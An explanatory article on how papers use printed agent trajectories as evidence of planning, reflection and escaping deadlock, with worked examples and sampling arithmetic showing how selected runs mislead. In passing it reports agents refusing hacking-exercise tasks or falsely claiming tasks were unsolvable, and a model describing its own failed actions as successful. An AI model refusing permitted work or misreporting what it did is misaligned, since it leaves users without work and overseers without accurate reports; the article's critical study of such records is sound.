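# Reading Reasoning Traces as Evidence That Language-Model Agents Plan and Correct Themselves

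## What an agent's trajectory records and how papers use it

A language-model agent is a system in which a large language model, a program that generates text, works on a task over many steps. At each step, the model chooses an action and receives the result before choosing the next. Agents typically have tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter, and they decide the order of their own steps. Researchers test them in simulated households, online shops, software repositories and hacking exercises. Every run leaves a written record called a trajectory. Since 2022, many papers have printed trajectory excerpts as evidence that an agent plans ahead, notices its mistakes and corrects them. How strongly a few printed runs can support that conclusion depends first on what a trajectory contains.

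### The loop and its three records

Suppose an agent has to put a clean cup on a shelf in a simulated kitchen. The simulator describes the scene in words (the observation). The model writes a sentence or two about what to do (the reasoning trace) and then issues a command (the action). The simulator answers with a new description or an error message (the feedback), which serves as the next observation. An invented run might go like this:

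| Step | What the model wrote | What it did | What the simulator returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cups are usually in the cupboard, so I will look there first. | open cupboard | The cupboard holds two plates. |
| 2 | No cup here. I should try the sink instead. | go to sink | There is a dirty cup in the sink. |
| 3 | The cup is dirty. I must wash it before I put it away. | take cup | You are holding the dirty cup. |
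| 4 | The cup is clean now, so it can go on the shelf. | put cup on shelf | The dirty cup is on the shelf. Task not complete. |

Read alone, the model's sentences suggest a sensible agent that changes its plan when the cupboard turns out to hold plates and remembers the washing. But the list of actions contains no washing, and the simulator's last line records a failure. The model produces both the sentences and the commands, so only the simulator's replies are outside evidence of what happened in the kitchen.

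*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gave this loop a form that agent developers still use. At step *t*, the agent has a context *c*ₜ = (*o*₁, *a*₁, …, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ), which contains everything it has observed and done so far, and a policy π(*a*ₜ | *c*ₜ) that picks the next action. *ReAct* enlarged the set of possible actions from *A* to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is the space of language. A "thought" is an action taken from *L*. It has no effect on the environment and returns no observation, so *c*ₜ₊₁ is just *c*ₜ plus the thought. A thought can therefore affect the rest of the run only by influencing what the model generates afterwards, and the definition doesn't guarantee that it will, as the unwashed cup illustrates.

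Real trajectories are much longer than four rows. *AgentDiagnose* (Ou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a trajectory as a series of triples of observation, reasoning and action that can run to hundreds or thousands of steps. The stored log often holds more. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) lists timestamps, error codes and counts of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. According to Transluce, which makes a viewer for such logs, a single transcript can have hundreds of thousands of tokens. Any printed excerpt is therefore a small part of one run, usually out of many.

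### Scores and training

Papers usually summarize an agent's performance by its success rate, the share of attempts that reach the goal. In WebShop, a simulated online store, an attempt succeeds only if the chosen product meets every requirement in the customer's request. The success rate makes systems easy to compare, but it lumps together very different failures. *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes 6,390 runs on 71 hacking exercises by agents built on nine models. One agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts. Several others often gave up on difficult tasks, and about 30% of their messages said, in effect, that the task had no solution. The success rate alone would not distinguish refusing or giving up from inability, which is a good reason to read trajectories.

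Two kinds of training shape what a model writes in its reasoning traces. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on example responses so that it imitates them. If the examples contain phrases such as "let me check that again", the model learns to write those phrases too. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, a scoring rule rates them, and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more probable. If the rule scores only the final answer, training reinforces whatever text came before a correct answer, including any detours.

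### From ReAct to the "aha moment"

The opening figure of *ReAct*, an early and much-imitated side-by-side comparison, shows two runs of ALFWorld, a text-based household game. An agent that only acts gets stuck looking for a pepper shaker in the wrong place, while an agent that also writes thoughts keeps track of its subgoals. Yao and colleagues argued that people could inspect such traces "to understand the decision basis of model actions", a strong claim that the figure alone could not have supported.

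The ReAct paper also reports success rates and a count of failures, the latter less well known than its figure. On 134 household games that the agent had not seen before, the best ReAct prompt succeeded in 71% of cases, against 45% for the best version without thoughts. The researchers also labelled 200 question-answering runs by hand. They drew these at random, half from ReAct and half from a method that reasons without acting, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Among ReAct's failures, 47% were reasoning errors, a category that included runs in which the model repeated its earlier thoughts and actions and could not get out of the loop.

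Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, added written reflections between attempts. After a failed attempt, the model writes a short account of what went wrong, which the system stores and includes in the context at the start of the next attempt. The paper prints a failed household run, the reflection and the successful retry. It also reports that the agent eventually completed 130 of the 134 games over repeated trials, whereas a comparison agent that could also start afresh, but without reflections, stopped improving between the sixth and seventh trials. In a common fault similar to the invented cup, the comparison agent's text treated an object as already in hand when it was not, and a long string of useless actions followed.

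An appendix to *Reflexion* reports a less successful case. Shinn and colleagues tested the agent on 100 WebShop requests and stopped after four trials because it showed no sign of improvement. The method still produced reflections, but the researchers judged them unhelpful. A reader could not have predicted this from the household example alone.

One of the most famous printed traces comes from outside agent research. It appears in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek on models it trained largely by reinforcement learning. One of them, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, was rewarded for correct final answers and for a format that separated the reasoning from the answer. The report prints part of an intermediate version's work on an algebra problem. Partway through, the model writes "Wait, wait. Wait.", calls this "an aha moment" and starts over from the original equation. The model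 takes no actions in an environment, and the excerpt ends before any answer, so it cannot show whether starting over helped.

DeepSeek's researchers nevertheless read the passage as a sign that the model had learned to give a problem more thinking time by re-evaluating its first approach. During training, the model's accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition for school students rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. This gain is consistent with their reading, but the passage does not establish that re-evaluation caused it. In an appendix, the researchers report the frequency of ten "reflective" words chosen by three experts, which rose five- to seven-fold during training. "Wait" was nearly absent at first and became frequent after step 8,000. These counts are evidence that the model came to use such wording regularly, though the list also includes "but" and "however", which appear in any long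 argument.

The reasoning style of DeepSeek-R1, the more polished model that followed, was partly a design choice. Annotators rewrote sample traces in a natural, conversational style, a language model rewrote more of them the same way, and DeepSeek used the results for fine-tuning. DeepSeek warns in its report that the vivid reasoning patterns "primarily reflect DeepSeek-engineered heuristics" and may lead to unwarranted trust. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, raised a more general objection with a reporter for Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*. He argues that training that rewards a whole output for its final answer gives no reason to think the model has learned a sound process. Other researchers have since tested how common and how useful such "aha moments" are.

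Papers still print contrasting runs, although the models used in the first such papers have been superseded. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) contrasts a household agent that loops with one that stops to reflect, and *AgentSpec* (2026) pairs failed and successful runs in a small grid world.

### How papers and tools display trajectories

Besides the single annotated run and the side-by-side figure, two other forms of display have become common, and they preserve different information. A timeline drops most of the text and keeps the order of events. In *A Time-Based Visualization for Agent-Based Codebase Interactions*, Kawamoto, Higo and Kula draw each step of a coding agent as a small coloured mark: blue for finding files, green for reading, red for editing and yellow for running something. In one comparison, two attempts at the same bug both edit the code, but only one goes on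 to run tests. The missing test is easier to notice as an absence of yellow than it would be in a quoted passage. Kawamoto and colleagues did not assess whether either repair worked, so the comparison covers only the process.

A merged graph combines many runs into one graph. In *GraphACM* (2026), each node is a situation, each arrow is an action that leads from one situation to the next, and runs that reach the same situation share a node. *GraphACM* defines a situation by the current environment together with a summary of relevant earlier information, because an agent that has already searched the cupboard faces a different decision from one that has just walked in, even if the kitchen looks identical. Where the arrows leaving a node diverge, they show what different runs did at the same point.

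*TraceGraph* (Nian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single run does not show whether another model reached a similar state, avoided the trouble or recovered by a different route. The paper pools runs by five models and groups similar steps into regions. It calls regions associated with poor outcomes "traps" and those associated with good outcomes "productive cores", and it counts a run that visits a trap and later reaches a core as a "repair". Annotators judged 36% of a sample of 50 trap regions to be exploration, so an agent in a trap may be doing something reasonable.

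Software for viewing trajectories has multiplied along with these forms. *Agent Trajectory Explorer* (Desmond, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool built at IBM because raw trajectories are hard for people to analyze. Users can browse and annotate runs in it. *Graphectory Viewer* (Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand, 2026) turns coding agents' runs into graphs. Users can open any node to see the thought, action and observation, and can compare failed runs with successful ones. Chronological logs can also obscure dependencies, since a step may depend on a file made much earlier and be unrelated to the step just above it. *AgentTrails* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that reconstructs these dependencies and aligns several runs, but Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no benchmark of correct dependencies for checking such reconstructions.

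All this makes trajectories quicker to read, and a reader who can find the relevant step among thousands depends less on the excerpts an author chose. But it does not by itself measure correction. Ou and colleagues criticise earlier viewers for replaying a run step by step without quantifying how well the agent backtracked from an error or structured its plan. Their own toolkit uses a language model to score such qualities, and the results suggest why others had not tried this. On 30 trajectories that people had also scored, the correlation between human and automatic scores was 0.78 for breaking a task into parts. It was lowest, at 0.39, for backtracking and exploration, the behaviour that papers most often highlight in side-by-side figures.

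Dubois and colleagues, whose guide draws on practice at the British and American government AI institutes and elsewhere, recommend reading transcripts by hand early in any analysis. They also stress that this exploration alone is not rigorous evidence, and that claims about trends need systematic statistics across transcripts or conditions.

### Four steps from a printed run to a conclusion

A paper that prints a run and concludes that its model corrects itself is making an inference in four steps, usually without separating them:

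1. This run shows the behaviour.
2. The model does it regularly.
3. The written reasoning produced it.
4. The behaviour improves results.

Each claim needs its own evidence. Whether a run shows re-planning depends on how the term is defined and on a close reading of the run. The cup example is ambiguous because going from the cupboard to the sink is a change of plan, but the agent never does the washing it said it would do. To show that the behaviour is regular, researchers have to count how often it occurs in runs that weren't chosen for being interesting. To show that the reasoning produced the action, they have to change or remove the reasoning text and see whether the action changes. To show that the behaviour improves results, they have to compare outcomes on the same tasks with and without it.

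Success at one step does not carry over to the next, as later work on ReAct illustrates. ReAct's prompts contained a few worked examples written by people, and agents given examples with thoughts did better than agents given the same examples without them. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) found that performance in tasks such as ALFWorld came from the close similarity between the worked examples and the task at hand, not from interleaving reasoning with action or from the particular content of the reasoning. Even changes as small as using synonyms in the examples could make the agent perform worse.

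## What counts as reflecting, re-planning and escaping a deadlock

Readers can easily credit an agent with reflecting, re-planning or escaping a deadlock when it has done something else that reads much the same. Definitions of these behaviours help only if readers can check them against the trajectory.

| Behaviour | What the trajectory must contain | Common misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection | Text that re-examines an identifiable earlier thought, answer or action | Taking the text for a correction when the agent carries on as before |
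| Re-planning | An old plan and a new one whose remaining actions differ | Taking a newly written plan for a new plan when it holds the same actions |
| Escaping a deadlock | A stretch without progress while the goal is still reachable, then real progress | Taking any way out for a skill when blind trying would have found it |

### Reflection and re-planning

Reflection is the easiest of these to establish, because it consists only of text. The passage must refer to something specific that came earlier, such as a failed command or a doubtful assumption, and re-examine it. "The cupboard was empty, so my guess was wrong" qualifies even if the agent then opens the same cupboard. "Let me think carefully" does not qualify, because it re-examines nothing. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of agent metrics, similarly describes "plan reflection" as the stage that evaluates a plan's merits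 and shortcomings, which leaves out what the agent does as a result.

People who build agents know that an agent can notice an error without repairing it. *MobileUse* (2025) presents an agent that operates a phone, with one component that checks the latest action and suggests a fix. The agent can recognize an error and still fail again soon afterwards because earlier mistakes have accumulated, so another component reviews the last three to five steps together.

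Repeating an action after reflecting isn't always a fault. In *Embodied-Reasoner*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built training examples in which a household robot's arm temporarily fails to carry out a command. The robot notes the failure in its text, issues the same command again, and succeeds. To judge a repeated action, a reader has to know what the agent faced, because retrying is right after a temporary malfunction but not after finding a cupboard empty.

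Re-planning takes more evidence to establish, because the record must contain an earlier plan, written as a list of actions, and a later one to compare with it. *SDA-PLANNER* (2025) describes "local" re-planning as regenerating the plan from the current time step. This is a common use of the word, but software can regenerate a plan without changing it. An agent that starts the same list again from the beginning is retrying, and one that lists its next steps because the last list has run out is continuing. Only a list with different actions counts as re-planning here, and the comparison has to use the actions that the environment executed, since the model's names for them may be wrong. If an agent chooses one action at a time and never writes a plan, a reader can say that the action changed but not that a plan did.

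### Three things called deadlock

In this field, a deadlock is a stretch of a run in which the agent makes no progress although it could still reach the goal. The household agent that keeps looking for a pepper shaker in the wrong place is in a deadlock, which it could escape at any time by going somewhere else.

"Deadlock" has a different meaning in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and cannot pull them. A box pushed into the wrong corner stays there, which makes the puzzle unsolvable. A good player foresees this kind of deadlock and avoids it, since recovery is impossible. *Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026) has Sokoban test sets named "Deadlock", with three or four boxes. Success on them should not count as evidence that an agent can get itself unstuck.

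Engineers who work with fleets of robots use "deadlock" in yet another sense, for robots that block one another's way so that each waits for the others to move. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) addresses this kind of deadlock. The remedy there is coordination, and a robot may be stuck through no error of its own. A claim that a model "avoids deadlock" could therefore refer to persistence, foresight or coordination among robots.

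Researchers can identify a stalled run by measuring its lack of progress. *Stuck in Place* (2026) does this for planners that push a block towards a target. These planners are not language models, but choose actions by predicting the results with a learned model. The paper counts an episode as stalled if the block moves less than 5 pixels and turns less than 5 degrees between planning steps 20 and 30. In four of the test settings, at least 97% of the failures were stalls by this rule. During these stalls, the planner kept predicting that each group of actions would bring the block closer to the target, while the actual progress was zero. A language model that writes "I am getting closer" is also making a prediction, which can be checked against the object's actual position.

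Many agents lack such a clear measure of progress. *MobileUse* treats repeated actions and repeated screenshots as signs that the phone agent is stuck. These signs are useful, but they can be misleading, for example when a user's request requires scrolling down a long page. They can also miss an agent that wanders among many different screens without making progress. Loop rates, discussed in later sections, have the same weakness.

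Escape by chance is the hardest look-alike to exclude. If an object is in one of *m* places that the agent hasn't tried, an agent that picks among them at random, without repeats, finds it within *j* tries with probability *j*/*m*. With eight places, the next try succeeds one time in eight, and eight tries always suffice. An agent with no insight will therefore often escape if the step limit is generous. In the study of mobile robots, even an agent that moved at random sometimes reached its destination. A single escape is weak evidence of insight until someone has estimated how often random tries would have done as well.

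### A ball, a sofa and three "replannings"

A run printed in *Reinforced Reasoning for Embodied Planning* (2025) illustrates these distinctions. Wu, Fan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a fairly small model that takes in images and text, to plan household tasks. They tested it in two simulated environments: EB-ALFRED, which resembles its training tasks, and EB-Habitat, which has different scenes, objects and actions. The run took place in EB-Habitat, with the instruction "Move a ball to the sofa."

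The model chooses from a numbered list of actions. For each step of its plan it writes both a number and a name, and the simulator follows the number. If an action fails, the test software asks the model for a new plan. The run contains four plans:

| Plan | What the model wrote about the ball | Numbers in the plan | What the simulator executed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It is on the floor near the TV stand. | 8, 16, 12, 56 | Navigate to the TV stand; try to pick up the ball | Invalid: the ball is not near the robot |
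| 2 | It was not at the TV stand. It is on the floor next to the plant. | 8, 16, 12, 56 | Navigate to the TV stand; try to pick up the ball | Invalid, with the same message |
| 3 | It is probably on the floor, and the robot has been too far away. | 6, 16 | Navigate to table 1; pick up the ball | The robot is holding the ball |
| 4 | The robot has already picked it up from table 1. | 12, 56 | Navigate to the sofa; put the ball down | Task success |

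Wu and colleagues label the three transitions between these plans "Replanning", but only one fits the definition.

Plan 2 contains the same four numbers as plan 1, in the same order. Its text is a real reflection, because it refers to the previous action and includes the observation that the ball was not at the TV stand, but the plan then sends the robot back there. The only difference in the list is the name beside number 8, which changes from "navigate to the ball" to the accurate "navigate to the TV stand". The action is still the one that just failed. Nothing suggests a temporary malfunction that would justify a retry, since the error message is an instruction to look elsewhere.

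Plan 3 counts as re-planning because it changes the action from number 8 to number 6. The change rescued the run, but the model gave the wrong account of where the robot was going. It called number 6 "navigate to the floor", whereas the simulator's name for it is "navigate to the table 1", and the ball was at the table. The model had written that the ball was not visible in the image and was likely to be on the floor, and its explanation never mentioned table 1.

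The model may have picked the wrong number for "the floor" and been lucky, or something in the image or in its training may have favoured the table without showing up in the text. The run fits both explanations. Researchers could distinguish them by restarting the model many times from just before plan 3 and counting how often it chose the table, a method that a later section describes.

The last "Replanning" label marks a continuation. Plan 3 ended with picking up the ball, so the model needed further steps to take it to the sofa, and numbers 12 and 56 had been in the plan from the start. The model also wrote at this point that "the previous attempts to pick up the ball were successful", although two of the three had failed.

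The agent failed twice in the same way, and the simulator twice advised it to go elsewhere. It then went elsewhere and finished the task. This supports only a modest conclusion, that the agent corrected its course in response to feedback and so ended a short deadlock. The run is not evidence that the agent found the ball because of its written diagnosis, and it doesn't show how often the model would recover in the same way.

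The mismatch between names and numbers is more awkward given a neighbouring figure in the same paper, which compares the trained model with an untrained one on moving a mug to the TV stand. The untrained model writes "place at the TV stand" beside number 51, which the simulator executes as placing the mug at table 2. Wu and colleagues mark this as an error because the action differs from the plan. Its text also includes a correct explanation of the previous failure. In the ball run, the trained model makes the same kind of mistake but ends up in the right place, and Wu and colleagues credit it with re-planning.

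### What the prompt and the training asked for

These traces sound reflective because the prompt asks for reflection. It instructs the model to describe the scene, summarize what has happened, explain "why the last action or plan failed" and then make a new plan. The answer must contain a field named "reasoning_and_reflection". When the model explains its last failure, it is following an instruction, so the explanation is not evidence that it would examine its mistakes unprompted.

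The field's name also doesn't reliably describe its contents. The model fills it in for every plan, including the first, when it has not yet done anything to reflect on. In a training example in the paper, the field just lists the steps for rinsing a ladle and putting it on the table. Counting these fields as reflections would therefore give one reflection per plan.

Training took place in two stages. In the supervised stage, the model learned to imitate 4,245 responses by Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, and these included the reasoning. In the reinforcement stage, a formula scored the model's own responses to 43,898 planning problems. One part of the score was for format:

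- 0.125 if all four required fields were present, "reasoning_and_reflection" among them
- up to 0.125 for the share of steps that had a number and a name
- up to 0.25 for the share of steps in which the number and the name belonged together

The other part, worth up to 1, rewarded accuracy. It compared the plan with a reference plan of *k* steps and counted *n*, the number of correct steps before the first mistake. The reward was *n*(*n* + 1)/[*k*(*k* + 1)]. With a four-step reference plan, a plan that made its first mistake at step three earned 6/20, or 0.3. A plan with a wrong first step earned nothing, even if the later steps were correct.

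Most of the score depended on the actions and at most a twelfth on the fields, so the training did not mainly reward looking reflective. But no part of the formula checked whether a reflection was true or whether the plan followed from it, so the model could earn the full score with any text in the reflection field.

The reinforcement stage gave the model no practice in recovering from its own failures. Wu and colleagues cut correct demonstrations into pieces, showed the model the correct actions so far and rewarded it for supplying the rest. They acknowledge that this stage involved no live interaction with a simulator. The model may still have learned something about recovery from Gemini's responses, which could include failed attempts, or it may have carried over a general ability.

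### Coherence on long tasks

Wu and colleagues write that their printed runs demonstrate the ability to "maintain long-horizon coherence" and to recover from intermediate failures. The runs they print in full take four, four and eight actions. In the benchmark they use, the long-horizon category contains tasks that often need more than 15. Their own measurements for this category are much less encouraging than the examples:

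| Measure | EB-ALFRED, before training | EB-ALFRED, after | EB-Habitat, before training | EB-Habitat, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, all categories | 1.7% | 35.6% | 12.7% | 20% |
| Success, long tasks | 0% | 6% | 6% | 8% |
| Goal conditions met, long tasks | 20.5% | 18% | 11.1% | 9.3% |

Training improved overall success rates, by a large margin in EB-ALFRED, where the trained model did better than GPT-4o-mini (22%) and slightly better than a version of Qwen2.5-VL about ten times its size. It improved very little on long tasks. The success rates in individual categories are all even numbers, as they would be with 50 tasks per category. If so, the difference between 6% and 8% in EB-Habitat is a single task.

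The last row of the table shows partial credit, the share of a task's conditions that hold at the end of the run. On long tasks, this share was slightly lower after training in both environments. The differences are small enough to be noise, but they don't support a claim of better coherence. In EB-ALFRED, the trained model also took more actions on long tasks, an average of 26.9 compared with 22.7 before training.

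The paper's main text calls the improvement on long tasks marginal and names planning depth as a problem for future research. Someone who read only the example runs in the appendix would get the opposite impression.

Wu and colleagues also found that longer reasoning did not go with better planning in their experiments. When they first trained the model on mathematics to make it write more, its responses became shorter again during training on household tasks.

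### Models that describe a loop and stay in it

An agent can correctly explain why it is in trouble and still fail to get out, just as it can get out with a wrong explanation. The clearest printed examples come from Li, Li and colleagues (2025). Their simulation, *IndustryNav*, has 24 warehouses with moving workers and forklifts, and they have since extended it to models from 2026. The agent sees through a camera and knows its own position and its destination's. At each step it writes an observation and a brief reason, then moves forward, turns or stops.

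The agent's prompt includes a record of its five most recent steps and tells it to use this record to avoid loops. The agent is supposed to turn if a move forward has left its position unchanged. The goals are reachable, since a conventional route-planning program with a map reached all of them.

Li and colleagues print 24 selected moments from the runs of eight models, each with the model's observation, reasoning and action. In some, the model recognizes an obstacle and goes around it. In others, it keeps circling or keeps pushing against an obstacle that has already blocked it. In one case, Qwen 3.8 Flash explicitly recognizes that it is in a loop but fails to resolve it. Li and colleagues conclude that describing a loop "does not always translate into a corrective action". They add that the cases do not establish how often each failure occurs, and that each panel shows a single state rather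 than a whole run. This last caveat matters because identifying an escape requires seeing the states before and after it.

A change of action is not enough either. In one failed run, GPT-5-Mini reached a storage rack and spent 91% of its actions turning. Turning when blocked follows the prompt and changes the camera view each time, but the agent never left the blocked area. In another run, Claude Sonnet 5 kept pushing along a rack, with 95% of its forward moves registering as collisions, and finished 24 metres from its goal. A test for repeated actions would catch both runs. A test for repeated camera images might miss the turning run for a while, but measuring the distance covered would catch it at once.

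The paper also classifies all the failures, which helps show how typical its examples are. Of 776 failed runs by the eleven language models, 62% made substantial progress and then ran out of steps, and 27% made little net progress towards the goal. Being stuck at an obstacle was the main failure in 60% of Claude Sonnet 5's failed runs and 51% of GPT-5-Mini's. These labels describe the paths the agents took, not why they took them. Li and colleagues also trained a navigation policy by imitation. It writes no reasoning but was stuck at an obstacle in 39% of its failures, so the problem is not limited to agents that write out their reasoning.

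Gemini 3.8 Flash navigated better with a record of its recent steps. It reached its goal in 9% of runs with camera images alone and in 59% with the five-step record added, the best result of any language model in the standard set-up. With ten steps, the rate fell to 47%. Li and colleagues suggest that the record helps the agent avoid repeating recent mistakes and that older entries may be out of date. The comparison does not isolate the record's effect on loops, because an agent with a memory may also choose better routes in the first place.

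### Claims that an agent avoids getting stuck

Some papers credit their method with avoiding deadlock. *AgentSpec* gives a typical example from its grid world. A ReAct agent meets a wall, turns right to look for an opening and goes back and forth along the same row until it exceeds the step limit. According to the caption of the paired run, an agent with a different reasoning component "avoids local oscillation" and reaches the goal, though with some inefficiency. This is a fair description of the two runs, but the successful agent was never caught in the oscillation, so the pair doesn't show an agent escaping a deadlock. Either agent might also behave differently on another attempt.

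It is harder to tell from a trajectory that a model avoided a deadlock than that it escaped one, because an avoided deadlock never happens. In the Sokoban examples in *Train An Imaginative Agent*, the model generates images of the positions its moves would lead to, rejects some lines of play and commits to one. The paper prints what the model expected beside what happened when the simulator carried out the chosen plan, and it keeps the model's assessments separate from the recorded result, which is good practice. But the rejected lines have no such check, because they were never played. If the model rejected a move because it would trap a box, a reader would need to know whether the box really would have been trapped, which a Sokoban solver could often check.

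The same paper follows one selected starting position from each test set through four stages of training. With three boxes, the model fails at the first stage and succeeds at the later three. With four boxes, it fails at the first two stages and succeeds at the last two. One position cannot show how well the model does on the others in its set, even though the sequence looks like a skill developing. The paper reports its aggregate results separately.

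Hong, Huang and colleagues (2026) make the broadest claim of this kind in *Learning from Trials and Errors*, where they say their qualitative analyses show reflection reducing repetitive failures. Their method, Reflective Test-Time Planning, uses reflection to choose actions and train the agent, not just to fill a field in a response. Before acting, the agent generates several candidate actions, and a model comments on each and scores it from 0 to 100. The agent executes the highest-scoring one, and another model then comments on the result. At certain points, such as when the agent leaves a room or fails repeatedly, this second model rescores earlier actions in hindsight. The system then uses these scores to train the agent by reinforcement learning during the run.

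Here the link between reflection and later behaviour is part of the design, and Hong and colleagues also have better evidence than their example runs. To test whether the method succeeds merely because it takes about three times as long on each step, they gave an agent without the reflective components three times as many steps. That agent averaged 8.5% success on long household tasks, compared with 8.8% with the normal number of steps and 33.7% for the full method. The extra steps did not help, so escape by chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference. However, the comparison measures success rather than how often either agent repeated a failed action, so it doesn't directly test the claim about repetitive failures.

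Hong and colleagues also found that adding reflection can make an agent do worse. On tasks whose steps must be done in a certain order, the agent succeeded in 11.1% of cases with no reflective components. When it was trained on reflections made after acting but did not compare candidate actions beforehand, it succeeded in only 3.2%. They suggest that it was learning from poorly chosen actions.

### A count of repeated searches

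In one example from Zhang and colleagues, a household robot looks for coffee in a real kitchen, rules out the countertop and the dining table, and finds the coffee in a cabinet, while OpenAI's o3-mini goes back to the same area three times. Zhang and colleagues also measure such returns, which most comparisons of this kind do not. Their repetitive exploration rate is the number of returns to places already visited divided by the total number of visits. A robot that visits A, B, B, C and C has returned twice in five visits, so its rate is 40%.

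On a test set of 809 simulated tasks, the trained model had a repetition rate of 18% and a success rate of 81%, compared with 28% and 57% for o3-mini. The claim that the trained model searches with less repetition is therefore based on a measurement over many runs, and the example only illustrates it.

It is less clear whether reflection is the cause. Zhang and colleagues trained the model in three stages: imitating simple runs, learning from its own successful searches, and finally "reflection tuning" on runs with inserted malfunctions or corrected mistakes. The model's repetition rate was already low after the second stage. Reflection tuning then raised success from 65% to 81%, and from 27% to 54% on tasks that combine several errands. But it also added about 2,000 runs containing correct actions, so some of the improvement may come from those actions and not from the reflective text.

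To produce the training data, the researchers first fixed the sequence of actions and then had GPT-4o write a thought explaining each upcoming action. The model therefore learned from explanations written to fit decisions already made. The trained model's explanations could still guide its actions, but their fluency isn't evidence that they do.

The count needs some care because it can treat a useful return as repetition, as one of the paper's own examples shows. The robot has to put bread on the counter and an egg in the sink. It opens the fridge looking for the bread and sees only an egg. Later, with the bread in place, it writes that it remembers the egg and goes straight back to the fridge. This is the kind of memory the paper sets out to demonstrate, but under the formula it is also a repeated visit, one of five visits in the run, which makes the repetition rate 20%.

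## How choosing the cases changes what they show

A run that meets these definitions shows that a behaviour happened once. How much it shows about what the model usually does depends on how the researchers chose the run. When they print one run out of hundreds, a reader who doesn't know how they chose it can easily mistake a rare behaviour for a common one.

### The chance of finding an example

Suppose a behaviour appears in a share *p* of an agent's runs, and the runs are independent. Each run lacks the behaviour with probability 1 − *p*, so *N* runs all lack it with probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ. The chance of finding at least one example is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

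If *p* is 2% and *N* is 300, the chance is about 99.8%. There will be six examples on average, so the researchers can even pick the best-looking one. The chance rises quickly with the number of runs:

| Share of runs with the behaviour | 50 runs | 300 runs | 3,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4.9% | 25.9% | 95.0% |
| 1% | 39.5% | 95.1% | over 99.9% |
| 2% | 63.6% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 99.5% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

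Real runs may not be independent. If something they share, such as a badly worded prompt, sometimes suppresses the behaviour in all of them, the chance of finding an example is lower than the formula gives. By contrast, if some tasks bring out the behaviour more often than others, the chance is at least as high as the formula gives using the average rate.

The same printed example can be fairly strong evidence about a model or almost none, depending on how researchers found it. Suppose one model shows a behaviour in 2% of runs and another shows it in 50%. Researchers who search 300 runs of either model will almost certainly find an example, so finding one hardly helps to tell the two models apart. If they instead draw a single run at random, the behaviour is 25 times as likely to appear with the 50% model.

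In the hardest setting of *Train An Imaginative Agent*, the model sees only the starting position and has to plan every move without seeing any real result. It solved 3% of the large mazes this way. The appendix includes one of these successes, a 13-move run whose caption labels it "selected", and elsewhere includes a failure. Printing both is better than printing only the success, but showing one of each makes success look as likely as failure.

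### Side-by-side figures

A figure that contrasts two models seems to offer more, because the weaker model serves as a comparison. But two equally good models will also produce plenty of contrasts. Suppose models A and B each succeed on 30% of 300 tasks, independently. A succeeds where B fails with probability 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, which gives 63 tasks on average:

| | B succeeds | B fails |
|---|---|---|
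| A succeeds | 27 | 63 |
| A fails | 63 | 147 |

A researcher who wants to show that A is better can choose from about 63 pairs of runs, and so can a researcher who prefers B. Any of these pairs is likely to look instructive, because the successful run will usually contain some sensible step that the failed run lacks, which is often why it succeeded.

In practice, both models tend to find the same tasks easy and the same tasks hard, which lowers the number. Let *q*ᵢ be the chance that either model solves task *i*. The expected number of tasks on which A succeeds and B fails is the sum of *q*ᵢ(1 − *q*ᵢ) over all tasks, which equals

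*N* × [*q̄*(1 − *q̄*) − Var(*q*)],

where *q̄* is the average chance of success and Var(*q*) is the variance of the chances across tasks. If every task has a 30% chance, the variance is zero and the answer is 63. If half the tasks have a 50% chance and half have 10%, it is 51. If a quarter have a 90% chance and the rest have 10%, it is 27. It reaches zero only if both models always solve the same 90 tasks and never solve the other 210.

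This formula also applies when A and B are the same model. Two runs of one model on the same task also have the same chance of success, so they produce just as many contrasts. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) measured how much such runs vary by repeatedly testing agents on OSWorld, a set of tasks that people do with ordinary desktop software. In ten attempts at each task, an agent built on GPT-5 succeeded at least once on about 78% of tasks but succeeded every time on only about 36%. On about 42% of tasks, then, it both succeeded and failed, and someone could present one of each as the work of two different models.

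Their data also show the effect of shared difficulty. In a set of three attempts per task, the same agent succeeded in 57.6% of attempts overall and in all three on 45.4% of tasks. If all tasks had been equally hard, it would have succeeded in all three on only 19%, so some tasks were evidently easy for it and others nearly hopeless. These figures imply mixed results on between 18% and 37% of tasks. Two of its runs would therefore give a success followed by a failure on roughly 18 to 37 tasks per 300, compared with 73 if the tasks had been equally hard. Two different models of the same strength would probably give a number between that range and 73, because they share only part of their difficulties. Even 18 such tasks would give an author plenty of cases to choose from.

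Turning off the randomness in a model's output, so that it always chooses the most probable next token, did not remove this variation in the three smaller models that Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested. Two became more consistent and one less so, and for all three, the share of tasks completed on every attempt was still lower than the average success rate. Cosmetic changes to the screen also reduced the share of tasks on which Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded three times out of three, from 61.2% to 55.7%.

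Ambiguous instructions were another cause. When the researchers rewrote the tasks to make the requirements explicit, the share of tasks on which the GPT-5 agent succeeded three times rose from 45.4% to 57.6%. Ambiguity may also explain figures in which one model seems to understand the user and the other doesn't. The instruction may have had two reasonable readings, and each model may choose either one in a given run.

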